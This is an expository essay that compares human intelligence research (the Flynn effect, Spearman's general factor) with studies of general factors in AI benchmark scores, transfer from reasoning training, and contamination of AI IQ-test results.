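Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023) analysed the results of US adults who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell on matrices, verbal reasoning, and series of letters and numbers, but rose on mentally rotating three-dimensional shapes. Because the participants were volunteers, the kind of people who took the test may have changed over those years.

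In the most recent results, from 1,223 people in German-speaking samples chosen to represent the population, scores on Raven's matrices stagnated between 2001 and 2011 but had risen again by 2024. Some of the increases were 11 IQ points per decade, and the data met the condition of measurement invariance.

A fall in scores should be interpreted as cautiously as a rise. Anyone who counts the twentieth-century gains as growth in intelligence should count the later Norwegian losses as a decline in it. But if much of the rise came from a particular approach to abstract problems, young men in Norway may now use that approach less, or less carefully, and still be as competent in general as before.

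### Hanson and Chalmers on where the rise would lead

In the 2012 symposium on Chalmers's paper, the economist Robin Hanson argued that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter. As Chalmers reports the objection, human intelligence is already growing through the Flynn effect and cultural development. Left to themselves, these would eventually produce any level of intelligence, including superintelligence, so the claim that machines will reach it adds little.

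Chalmers answered that Hanson had ignored the timescale, since Chalmers had claimed that superintelligence would arrive within centuries. At three points per decade, the Flynn effect would add 90 IQ points in 300 years, which would make people more intelligent but leave them far short of superintelligence. Chalmers accepted that economic and cultural development might be more powerful than the Flynn effect. But by Hanson's own account, growth on that scale had taken the last 100,000 years, and Chalmers found no argument that it would now take only a few centuries.

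Chalmers has the stronger argument here, and his figure of 90 points is generous to Hanson. It would bring the average IQ to 190 on today's norms, a score that only about one person in a billion would have if IQs followed a normal distribution exactly. Scores would have to keep rising at their old rate for three centuries to get there, and in some countries they have already stopped rising. For intelligence to rise as much, every point of score would also have to be a point of intelligence, which Flynn's paradox makes very hard to believe.

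Hanson's point about culture is stronger than his point about test scores. A society can do far more science than its ancestors because it has accumulated knowledge, instruments and institutions, even if its members are hardly more intelligent. IQ scores do not measure this kind of growth, and it does not depend on the link assumption.

The Flynn effect may have involved some feedback. One explanation Pietschnig and Voracek consider is the social multiplier, in which people become more intelligent when those around them do, because their surroundings become more stimulating. They think such effects help to explain why scores rose more on some kinds of test than on others. If they are right, rising ability helped to cause further rises, as in Good's argument, but the gains still slowed down.

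### What a gain on matrices was worth

The gains on knowledge tests give a rough measure of how far other abilities rose along with matrix scores. Over the whole period, knowledge scores rose about half a point for each point gained on fluid tests. Vocabulary and general knowledge are only a small part of general intelligence, and the figures for the two kinds of test come from different samples and countries. Even so, a forecaster who assumed that everything rose as fast as matrix scores would have overestimated the gains on some of the most widely used ability tests by about a factor of two.

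A forecaster could correct for this if the ratio of knowledge gains to fluid gains were constant, but it fell. In the decades up to the mid-1980s, knowledge scores rose about 0.7 points for each point on fluid tests (0.30 against 0.43 a year). After that, they rose less than 0.2 (0.04 against 0.22). Someone in 1987 who applied the earlier ratio and correctly predicted that fluid scores would keep rising by 0.22 points a year would have expected knowledge scores to rise by almost 4 points by 2011, but they rose by about 1.

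## Do AI systems that score higher on one test score higher on the others?

In most sets of results that researchers have analysed, AI systems that score higher on one test also score higher on the others. The researchers use the method that Spearman used with schoolboys. Each system takes several tests, and the researchers calculate how closely the scores agree and how well a single factor summarises them. Most of the systems are language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict the next word. The tests are benchmarks, standard sets of problems that developers use to compare models.

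### A strong general factor

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests, using data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. One test asks for the most plausible continuation of a story, such as what a dog trying to avoid a bath will do next. Others contain school mathematics, history passages, or questions about law and medicine. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variation in scores. In people, the average correlation is between 0.45 and 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation.

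The choice of tests explains some of this difference. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. None of them tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac accept that this may have inflated the general factor, but point out that even the verbal parts of a standard IQ test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people. Model scores also contain less random error, because a model doesn't get tired and can answer thousands of questions. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63.

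An earlier study by Burnell and colleagues (2023) covered 29 models and 27 tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports that the average correlation between tasks was 0.56 and that the researchers found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and text prediction. Comprehension accounted for a third of the variation that the tasks shared. The factors were correlated (0.51 for comprehension and reasoning), so the result doesn't rule out a general factor that influences all three.

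*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) describes how Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used such correlations to predict how models would do on other tasks, including ones where a model acts on its own over many steps. They summarised models' scores with principal components, which are weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variation as possible, and based their predictions on these components.

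Newer analyses cover later models or different tests. Zhu took 96 entries from a public leaderboard in July 2026. Some models appear more than once, at different settings for how much they reason before answering. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) uses results from the same leaderboard. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covers published scores for 39 major models, 19 of which had results on all five of its main benchmarks. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests models on text versions of tasks from psychology laboratories.

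| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the leading factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 | 39% |

These percentages depend partly on the number of tests. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first principal component explains (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variation. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 60 percent for five tests and 54 percent for 12. The same formula gives an average correlation of about 0.78 for Zhu's 79 percent and about 0.34 for the laboratory tasks' 39 percent, so the number of tests explains little of the gap between those two studies.

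### What the first component leaves out

The research organisation Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single index of capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component captures about half of the variation in these scores. A second component was borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it were good at tasks such as operating a computer, but poor at interpreting images and at advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI models.

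Krakauer also examined the correlations that remained after he removed the first component, the general factor. Competition mathematics still correlated with doctoral-level science questions (0.59), and primary-school arithmetic with writing short programs (0.53). Most of the other correlations became negative, which he interprets as trade-offs, such as one between knowledge and coding.

The negative correlations are weak evidence of trade-offs. Krakauer's first component gives the five tests almost equal weight, so what remains of a model's five scores after removing that component adds up to nearly zero. A model that is above its general level on some tests therefore has to be below it on others. Five quantities that add up to zero and vary equally have an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The two pairs of tests with positive correlations are more informative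 because they go against this tendency.

Zhu tested whether the leftover structure improves prediction. Four of his benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that require software tools. A model's average on the other 11 benchmarks accounted for 77 percent of the variation in its score on one of these four. Replacing the average with three factors raised this to 81 percent, though the advantage disappeared with some other prediction methods. A single average therefore loses little information when comparing current models.

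The correlations are weaker when the tests measure how a model behaves rather than how capable it is. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained only 47 percent of the variation and fitted the data poorly, so the paper used three factors. Strictness in refusing requests was almost unrelated to truthfulness (a correlation of 0.01).

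### Models are not separate individuals

Many language models are slightly modified copies of other models, so a large sample of them, unlike a large sample of people, may contain only a few independent cases. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and removed 85 percent of them, partly by deleting those with similar names and the same size. They got very similar results when they kept more of the models, so close copies probably didn't create the general factor. But this filter may have missed copies with different names. The median model in the final sample was about the size of Mistral 7B, a popular free model, and many models in the sample were probably adaptations of it or of a few others.

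Progress over time is another source of correlation. Suppose four old models score 20 or 30 on each of two tests, and four new ones score 70 or 80, with every combination of scores appearing once in each group. Scores on the two tests are uncorrelated within each group, but the correlation across all eight models is 0.96 because the new models beat the old ones on both tests. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between its benchmarks, and warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures, since models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

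Researchers can adjust for this by measuring how much better or worse each model scored than expected for its release date. In Krakauer's data, the adjustment reduced the first component's share of the variation in scores from 90 to 77 percent. A similar adjustment by Zhu reduced the first factor's share of the variation common to the tests from 75 to 60 percent, but his sample was too small to rule out that the drop was due to chance.

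Size has a similar effect. Models with more parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, tend to do better on most tests. In the sample of 591 models, the number of parameters correlated with the general factor at 0.54. Hou and colleagues found that removing the effect of size reduced their first component from 39 to 27 percent.

These adjustments may remove too much. If larger networks are better at everything, size is a common cause of the kind Spearman had in mind, and the correlations it produces are evidence for the link assumption. But that evidence applies only to systems that score higher because they are larger, not to those whose developers raised their scores by training them on similar problems.

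### Many abilities or one

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor in models. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only improve performance on all of those tasks together. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on each ability. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. In the contingent world, a gain on a reasoning test would be no reason to expect gains elsewhere, unless the developer had also worked on other abilities.

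The pattern in Claude's scores is slight evidence for the contingent world, as Epoch AI argues. Anthropic concentrated on coding and similar tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, but they might spend as much even if training on one task helped greatly with others.

A better test would use a benchmark that measures something unusual and no developer has trained for. If the deep explanation is right, scores on it should still follow the general factor. Outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training, so they cannot easily be sure that a benchmark qualifies. The laboratory tasks that Hou and colleagues used are closer to this ideal than ordinary benchmarks, since developers have little reason to train models on them, and the first component was much smaller there. But they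 tested only freely available models, many of them small, and did not check whether the models had seen the published materials.

Creative abilities seem to rise and fall together across models, and not just because the models differ in reasoning. *AGC-Bench* (2026) combined creativity tests into scores for six domains and found that one factor explained 81.5 percent of the variation among 83 models. After the researchers removed the part of the scores that a measure of fluid reasoning could predict, one factor explained 76.8 percent of what remained. The second figure is a share of the remaining variation, so it doesn't show how much of the original variation was due to reasoning.

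### Intelligence or achievement

Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their general factor is intelligence or achievement, which is what a model has learned. A student who had read every textbook would do well in every exam without being good at solving new problems. Developers train language models on far more text than any student has read, and their collections of text overlap, so differences in training could raise or lower all of a model's scores together.

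The psychologist Douglas Detterman raised a similar question in 2011, after IBM's Watson program beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. IBM had built Watson for that show, and Detterman thought it would probably do badly at reasoning. He proposed giving computers a new set of IQ tests written by experts. In the easier version of his challenge, programmers could add data and methods after seeing what the tests involved. In the harder version, the computer could use only the data and methods it already had. Detterman would count only success at the harder version as intelligence.

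Ilić and Gignac suggest that modern language models may partly meet the harder standard, because developers know not to train on the benchmarks. But the models often fail to apply what they have learned to new situations, and they make mistakes that people of modest ability would avoid. In another paper from 2024, Gignac and Szodorai argued that a test of intelligence must be new to whoever takes it, and that these systems may show more evidence of achievement than of intelligence.

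Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests included no matrix test and no good test of fluid reasoning, although tests of fluid reasoning are usually the best indicators of *g* in people. The test with the highest loading (0.96) was a mixture of algebra, statistics and econometrics. The three scores for specialised knowledge were almost interchangeable, with correlations of 0.98 or 0.99. The results therefore show that models' scores on exam-like tests have something in common, but not that a matrix score would measure it.

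### A falling share and a law about people

The general factor may have become weaker as models improved. Krakauer grouped the models by period and analysed each group separately, sometimes adding a benchmark of difficult science questions to the other four. The table shows how much of the variation the first component explained, with the number of models in brackets.

| Period | Four benchmarks | Five benchmarks |
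|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8) | 92% (7) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7) | 77% (7) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4) | – |

The latest period includes models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer thinks the general factor was strongest while every company was training larger networks on more text, and that it weakened when companies began to specialise in different things, such as long chains of reasoning, code or tool use.

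The 64 percent figure shows very little, because three components can always describe the scores of four models perfectly. Krakauer treats this result as descriptive and could not confirm a second factor in any period. The fall from 92 to 77 percent is better supported, but it rests on only seven models in each period. He argues that progress over time cannot explain the fall, since models within a period were released so close together. But the earlier period lasted 13 months, and scores on one of his benchmarks were rising by about 34 points a year, so some of the 92 percent may come from newer models beating older ones.

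The tests were also becoming too easy. When every model gets nearly everything right, chance errors determine the ranking, and correlations between tests fall even if the abilities are as closely related as before. In 2026, Zhu's first component explained 79 percent of the variation on a set of tests that included much harder ones. That is a reason to doubt that the general factor has kept shrinking, although his sample mixes models of different ages, which raises that percentage.

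Process overlap theory predicts a similar pattern in people, with weaker correlations among high scorers. Psychologists call this Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Detterman and Daniel reported in 1989 that correlations were highest in groups with low IQs, but not all later studies have found this. Tests that are too easy for able people can also produce the pattern, even if their abilities are as closely related as other people's.

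The law describes differences between people of different ability, whereas Krakauer compared successive generations of machines, but the causes could be similar. A weak language model that can't follow instructions will fail at almost everything, much as Kovacs and Conway's theory holds that poor control of attention holds a person back. Once developers have fixed such faults, the remaining differences may depend on what each company chose to work on. Researchers could test this by comparing strong and weak models released at about the same time, using tests hard enough for the strong ones. If the law holds for machines, correlations calculated from weak models will exaggerate how closely strong models' other abilities follow their reasoning scores.

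### The same test in a person and a machine

A test that measures one ability in people may measure a different one in a machine. Hou and colleagues compared their 54 models with published results from people. When asked to repeat nine digits in order, the models got the whole sequence right 75 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for people. When asked to repeat only three digits backwards, the models were right 61 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for people.

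A model can repeat the digits in order by copying them from text it can still consult, while a person has to hold them in memory. Reversing the digits is a separate operation, which many of the models did badly.

This comparison shows that measurement invariance fails if both tests depend on a single factor. If invariance held, the group with the higher average on that factor would do better on both tests. The models did much better on one and much worse on the other, so a difference in a single ability can't explain the results.

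People and models also made different mistakes. In the *n*-back task, a working-memory exercise, they had to say whether each letter matched the one two places earlier. People wrongly reported a match for 7 percent of ordinary letters and models for 33 percent, although the models could see all the earlier letters. In a text version of the Stroop task, both had to name a colour while ignoring a word for a different colour. The conflicting word reduced the models' accuracy from 93 to 56 percent, but people's only from 98 to 93 percent.

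Hou and colleagues then checked whether the categories that psychologists use for people also apply to models. Scores on the *n*-back and digit tasks, which both test working memory, had a correlation of 0.32 in people but only 0.08 in models. The researchers also sorted all 13 tasks into five groups, such as working memory and social reasoning, and predicted a model's score on one task partly from its scores on the others in the same group. About 15 percent of random groupings predicted scores at least as well.

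These results have limits. People did not take the text versions of the tasks, so some of the differences may come from the changes in format. Larger models showed much less interference in the Stroop task but still produced excess false matches in the *n*-back. No single group of people took all 13 tasks, so the researchers could not fit one factor model to people and machines together, which a full test of invariance would require.

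### An uneven profile

Measuring many abilities separately is one way to avoid relying on a single test. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this standard into ten abilities, taken from a widely used classification of human mental abilities. Each is worth up to 10 points, so a system that fully met the standard would score 100. The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

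| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Reasoning improved by 7 points, more than any other ability. The other nine gained an average of about 2.6 points, and three of them did not improve. The gain in reasoning was a poor guide to the changes in memory and speed. Both systems scored zero for storing memories, which means that neither could keep learning from its experience in the way the tests required, such as by remembering a person's preferences or the plot of a film from one occasion to the next.

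The comparison involves only two systems from one company, and developers have since released stronger ones. Some of the improvement came from handling new kinds of input. GPT-4 scored zero for processing images or sound, and the 10 points GPT-5 gained there need not reflect better reasoning.

The total depends on how one combines the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues add them with equal weights to reward breadth, which gives GPT-5 about twice GPT-4's total. If they had multiplied the ten scores, both systems would have scored zero, because neither could store memories. Adding makes sense if other abilities can compensate for a lack of memory, but multiplying would be better if that lack made a system useless for most work.

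The framework also assumes that categories based on human abilities suit machines. The evidence from the laboratory tasks gives reason to doubt this, at least for smaller models. For example, a system with a high working memory score may not do well on a new memory task, though a person with that score usually would. The profile is still useful as a list of what a system can and cannot do, because a system that can't remember last week's conversation lacks an ability that people have, however that ability is categorized.

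## Does training an AI system on one kind of reasoning improve its other abilities?

GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities, but OpenAI changed so much between the two models that nobody outside the company can tell which gains came from better reasoning. To learn more, researchers can train one model on a single kind of problem and test it on other kinds before and after. They have run many such experiments since 2025, mostly on small models that anyone can download. Scores on unrelated tests rose substantially in some experiments and fell in others.

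### Two ways to train a model to reason

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next word. It has absorbed a lot of knowledge but often answers questions badly. It may ramble or give its answer in the wrong form. Developers then train it further, usually using one or both of two methods.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked examples word by word. A stronger model, the teacher, often supplies the examples, and developers may discard any that end in a wrong answer.

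In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times without being shown how to solve it, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. Because a program has to be able to check the answers, developers mostly use mathematics and coding problems.

### Training on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model with 14 billion parameters, using the same 47,000 mathematics problems. A larger Qwen model wrote the solutions for fine-tuning, while the researchers supplied only the final answers for reinforcement learning.

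They then gave each version four mathematics tests and four other reasoning tests, on science, programming, planning and medicine. Another four tests needed little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a conversation. The table shows the average scores.

| Tests | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
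| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

The two trained models are almost equally good at mathematics, but on the tests that need little reasoning, one gained 7.5 points and the other lost 24.6. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the mathematics scores alone.

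Some of these changes probably have little to do with ability. The base model scored 10.7 on the planning test, which is less than guessing usually scores on multiple-choice questions, so it was probably not answering in the form the grader expected. Both kinds of training raised this score above 65. Without the planning test, the average for other reasoning rises from 36.6 to 46.2 after reinforcement learning, but only to 37.5 after fine-tuning. Part of the loss after fine-tuning may also have little to do with ability, because the fine-tuned model scored 2.3 on a test of telling facts from fabrications, where guessing should get about half the answers right.

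Huan and colleagues summarised transfer with an index:

transfer index = 100 × (average percentage gain on the other tests) / (average percentage gain on mathematics)

An index of 100 means that the other scores rose by the same percentage as mathematics, and a negative index means that they fell while mathematics improved. The size of the index is hard to interpret. The reinforcement-learning model's score on the planning test rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a gain of 511 percent, which accounts for almost nine tenths of its gain on other reasoning. A second fine-tuned model, whose teacher had answered without reasoning at length, improved at mathematics only from 27.7 to 32.3. Because the index divides by the gain in mathematics, this model's index for other reasoning was 741.5, compared with 79.6 for the reinforcement-learning model.

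The sign of the index is more informative. The researchers list it for 15 other models, nine trained with fine-tuning and six with reinforcement learning. On tests that need little reasoning, the index was negative for all nine fine-tuned models and positive for five of the six trained with reinforcement learning. This comparison is less fair than the controlled experiment, because most of the fine-tuned models started from versions that already followed instructions well and so had more ability to lose.

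Fine-tuning seems to do more damage than reinforcement learning because it changes more of the model's behaviour. Huan and colleagues checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token (a word or part of a word) that the trained models wrote. In a resignation email, the ranking had shifted for 14 tokens after reinforcement learning and for 158 after fine-tuning. The 158 included "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful when solving an equation but not in a resignation email. Fine-tuning teaches the model to copy all of a teacher's habits, whereas reinforcement learning starts from the model's own writing and mainly changes what affects the answer.

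### Wide transfer from games

Mathematics is part of science and programming, so some transfer between them is unsurprising. Games have less in common with most of the tests. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Base on tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game. The model played against itself and was rewarded only for winning. Its average win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in the three games rose from 18 to 47 percent. Its average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 34.0 to 44.5, although this training included no such questions.

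The researchers suggest that the model learned reasoning habits useful in both games and mathematics. Late in training, it worked through the possible cases one by one in 72 percent of games and 71 percent of mathematics solutions. Playing against an opponent that moved at random did not improve its reasoning scores, so practice at writing moves in the right format was not enough.

They gave other models the same training, with very different results:

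| Starting model | Earlier training | Average before | Average after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Base model | 34.0 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Base model | 39.5 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | Base model | 25.8 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Following instructions | 23.9 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 60.4 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

The base models gained at least four times as much as the others. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won fewer games of tic-tac-toe than a program that chose moves at random, which suggests it was making poor use of what it had already learned. Many kinds of training might have corrected this problem.

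Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, fine-tuned the same 4-billion-parameter base model on the written reasoning of a teacher model eight times its size. Training on the teacher's reasoning about a large set of computer-generated games raised the model's average on 13 tests from 45.5 to 62.5. Training on its reasoning about ordinary problems in mathematics, logic and spatial reasoning raised the average to 60.8. Training on the teacher's moves without its reasoning lowered the average to 28.8. The model therefore benefited mainly from examples of good reasoning, and it mattered much less whether they were about games. Playing against itself afterwards added only 2.4 points.

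These results also show that fine-tuning can transfer widely, at least to tests of reasoning and knowledge. Li and colleagues did not report results on tests like those where Huan and colleagues found the largest losses. The benefit did not appear in every model. The score of Mistral-Nemo, which already followed instructions, fell from 43.1 to 42.7 after it copied the teacher's play in the three SPIRAL games, but rose to 53.7 when it instead copied the teacher's solutions to ordinary problems.

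### Little transfer, and some losses

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason from a larger one, and trained it with reinforcement learning on 40,000 mathematics problems. Its accuracy in mathematics rose by 3.1 percentage points, but its average accuracy on tests of programming, medicine, law, finance and fact-checking fell by 1.8 points. Training another copy on 40,000 programming problems improved its programming but lowered its average accuracy on other tests.

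Some improvement did transfer between subjects, although the averages don't show it. The model trained on mathematics also got better at programming, but it got worse in subjects that depend more on knowledge and judgement. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over between subjects that require similar patterns of reasoning.

After the same mathematics training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy rose by 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points outside it. In both models, the change outside mathematics was about five points worse than the change in mathematics. This gap widened during training before levelling off, so measuring transfer early in training would have overestimated later transfer.

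Other experiments also found that transfer depends on the pair of subjects:

- In *lmgame-Bench* (2025), training on the puzzle game Sokoban or on Tetris helped with other games and with planning, but not with school mathematics.
- *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on puzzles improved mathematics but not programming.
- In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on logic problems raised accuracy on a logic test to about 97 percent, while training on mathematics or science brought much smaller gains.

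Training often transfers more widely in these models than in people, for whom working-memory training improved performance on similar tasks but hardly anything else. The experiments partly support the second step of the link assumption, from better reasoning to greater general intelligence. Better reasoning in one subject often improves reasoning in related ones, but the size of the gain depends on the training method and the model's earlier training, and abilities that depend less on reasoning can get worse. The figures all come from small models and may not apply to companies' leading models, which are trained on many subjects at once.

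### New abilities or existing ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. To test this, they compare how many problems a model solves on its first attempt with how many it solves at least once in *k* attempts, a measure called pass@*k*.

Suppose a base model has a 1 percent chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. Training raises the chance to 50 percent on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. The average success rate on a first attempt rises from 1 percent to 25 percent. But given 500 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first. Training has made the model much more useful but reduced the number of problems it can solve at all.

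Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that in several families of models, those trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

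A smaller experiment suggests the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested which parts of a model's solutions produced the improvement. Reinforcement learning had raised a base model's success rate on 120 competition problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions affected about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35 percent.

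The base model could therefore already carry out most of the steps. The other 4 percent may still have included the hardest ones, just as a tutor who helps a student with one step in 25 may supply the hardest part of the solution. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's own first choice for that 4 percent, most of the benefit of the later substitutions disappeared.

The clearest evidence that training can create new abilities comes from problems that a model could not solve before training, even in many attempts. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model with 4 billion parameters solved none of a family of puzzles in 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved all the test puzzles in that family. Because the training puzzles were of the same kind, this result shows that the model learned a new skill, but not a broad one.

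In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) claim that training on one kind of reasoning can give a model new abilities in another. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on logic puzzles and tested it on 100 very hard mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. It solved 16 before training, 23 after fine-tuning on a teacher's puzzle solutions, and 29 after reinforcement learning, or 36 when the reinforcement learning gave extra reward for unusual correct solutions. The researchers interpret this as a rise in the limit of what the model can do. However, 32 attempts may be too few to find that limit, since the base models that Yue and colleagues studied sometimes needed hundreds to catch up with their trained versions.

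The two positions are closer than they seem, because a new ability can be a combination of old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes simple steps more reliable, which lets the model complete long solutions that it could not complete before. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95 percent, it will succeed about 60 percent of the time. The model can then usually solve a problem that it almost never solved before, even though it has learned no new steps.

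### What this means for repeated self-improvement

An intelligence explosion requires each round of improvement to make another one possible. If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, a model that trains itself this way will eventually run out of abilities to improve. The trained model that Zhang and colleagues studied solved 19.3 percent of the competition problems on the first attempt and 61.4 percent within 256 attempts. If further training enabled it to solve that 61.4 percent on the first attempt, its score would more than triple and then stop rising. Someone who saw only the rising score could mistake the increase for the start of unlimited growth.

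Fine-tuning on a stronger teacher can get a model past such a limit, but the most capable system has no stronger teacher. Its makers would need another source of new abilities, such as a larger network, new data or a better training method.

If reliable steps combine into new abilities, the limit could move. A model would learn to reliably solve problems it had previously solved once in 1,000 attempts, which would bring harder ones within reach in the next round of training. Programs that learned the board game Go by playing against themselves improved far beyond human level, and Yue and colleagues think that better exploration and longer interaction with an environment might allow language models to discover new strategies. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that new behaviour is most likely to appear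 on problems at the edge of what a model can already do. Even then, the model would improve only at tasks whose answers can be checked, unless the gains transferred to other tasks.

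## What else could AI systems do once they scored well on reasoning tests?

Since 2024, leading AI systems have gone from failing some reasoning tests to solving nearly every problem on them. If general intelligence rose with those scores, the same systems should also have become much better at other things, such as paid work. But that comparison means little unless the scores reflect reasoning, which is doubtful for some tests.

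### Human IQ tests

The website TrackingAI gives AI models two IQ tests. One is a public online test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. The other is an "offline" test that TrackingAI does not publish. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* gives the results for o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, and Aigazine's *Grok-4 Expert Mode scores 136 on AI IQ tests* gives those for an xAI model.

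| Model | Published test | Unpublished test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| Grok-4 Expert Mode | 136 | 126 | 10 |

About one person in 120 has an IQ of at least 136, while about one in seven has an IQ of at least 116, so someone who saw only the published test would have ranked o3 far too high.

The likely reason is contamination, meaning that test problems or their answers were in the training data. Suppose a model can work out 60 percent of the problems on a test and has memorised the answers to half of them all. It will score 80 percent, because it also gets half of the remaining 40 percent right. A later model that reasons no better but has memorised more answers will score higher. Contamination also makes differences between models look smaller. A model that can work out only 30 percent of the problems will score 65 percent if it has memorised half of the answers,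 so it trails the first model by 15 points instead of 30.

A model that has never seen the exact problems can still learn the usual rules from online discussions of how to solve them.

On the unpublished test, o3's score fell by twice as much as Grok's. If the test were just harder, every model's score would fall by about the same amount. But a few lucky answers can shift an IQ score by several points, so two models are too few to rule out that explanation.

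Contamination doesn't explain all of the progress on these tests. Jaš (2025) analysed results from both kinds of test and found that earlier models had scored near the human average, while models from the previous year were often in the top 10 percent. The published test has since become useless for tracking the best models because, according to Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026), two of them had reached the maximum score of 145 by April 2026.

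### Altered versions of familiar problems

Researchers can also check for memorised answers by changing a problem so that it requires the same reasoning but has a different answer. In one kind of letter puzzle, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the solver has to change *ijk* in the same way. Most people answer *ijl*. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3 was as accurate as people on such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then tried variations, such as using an alphabet with the letters in a different order. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse.

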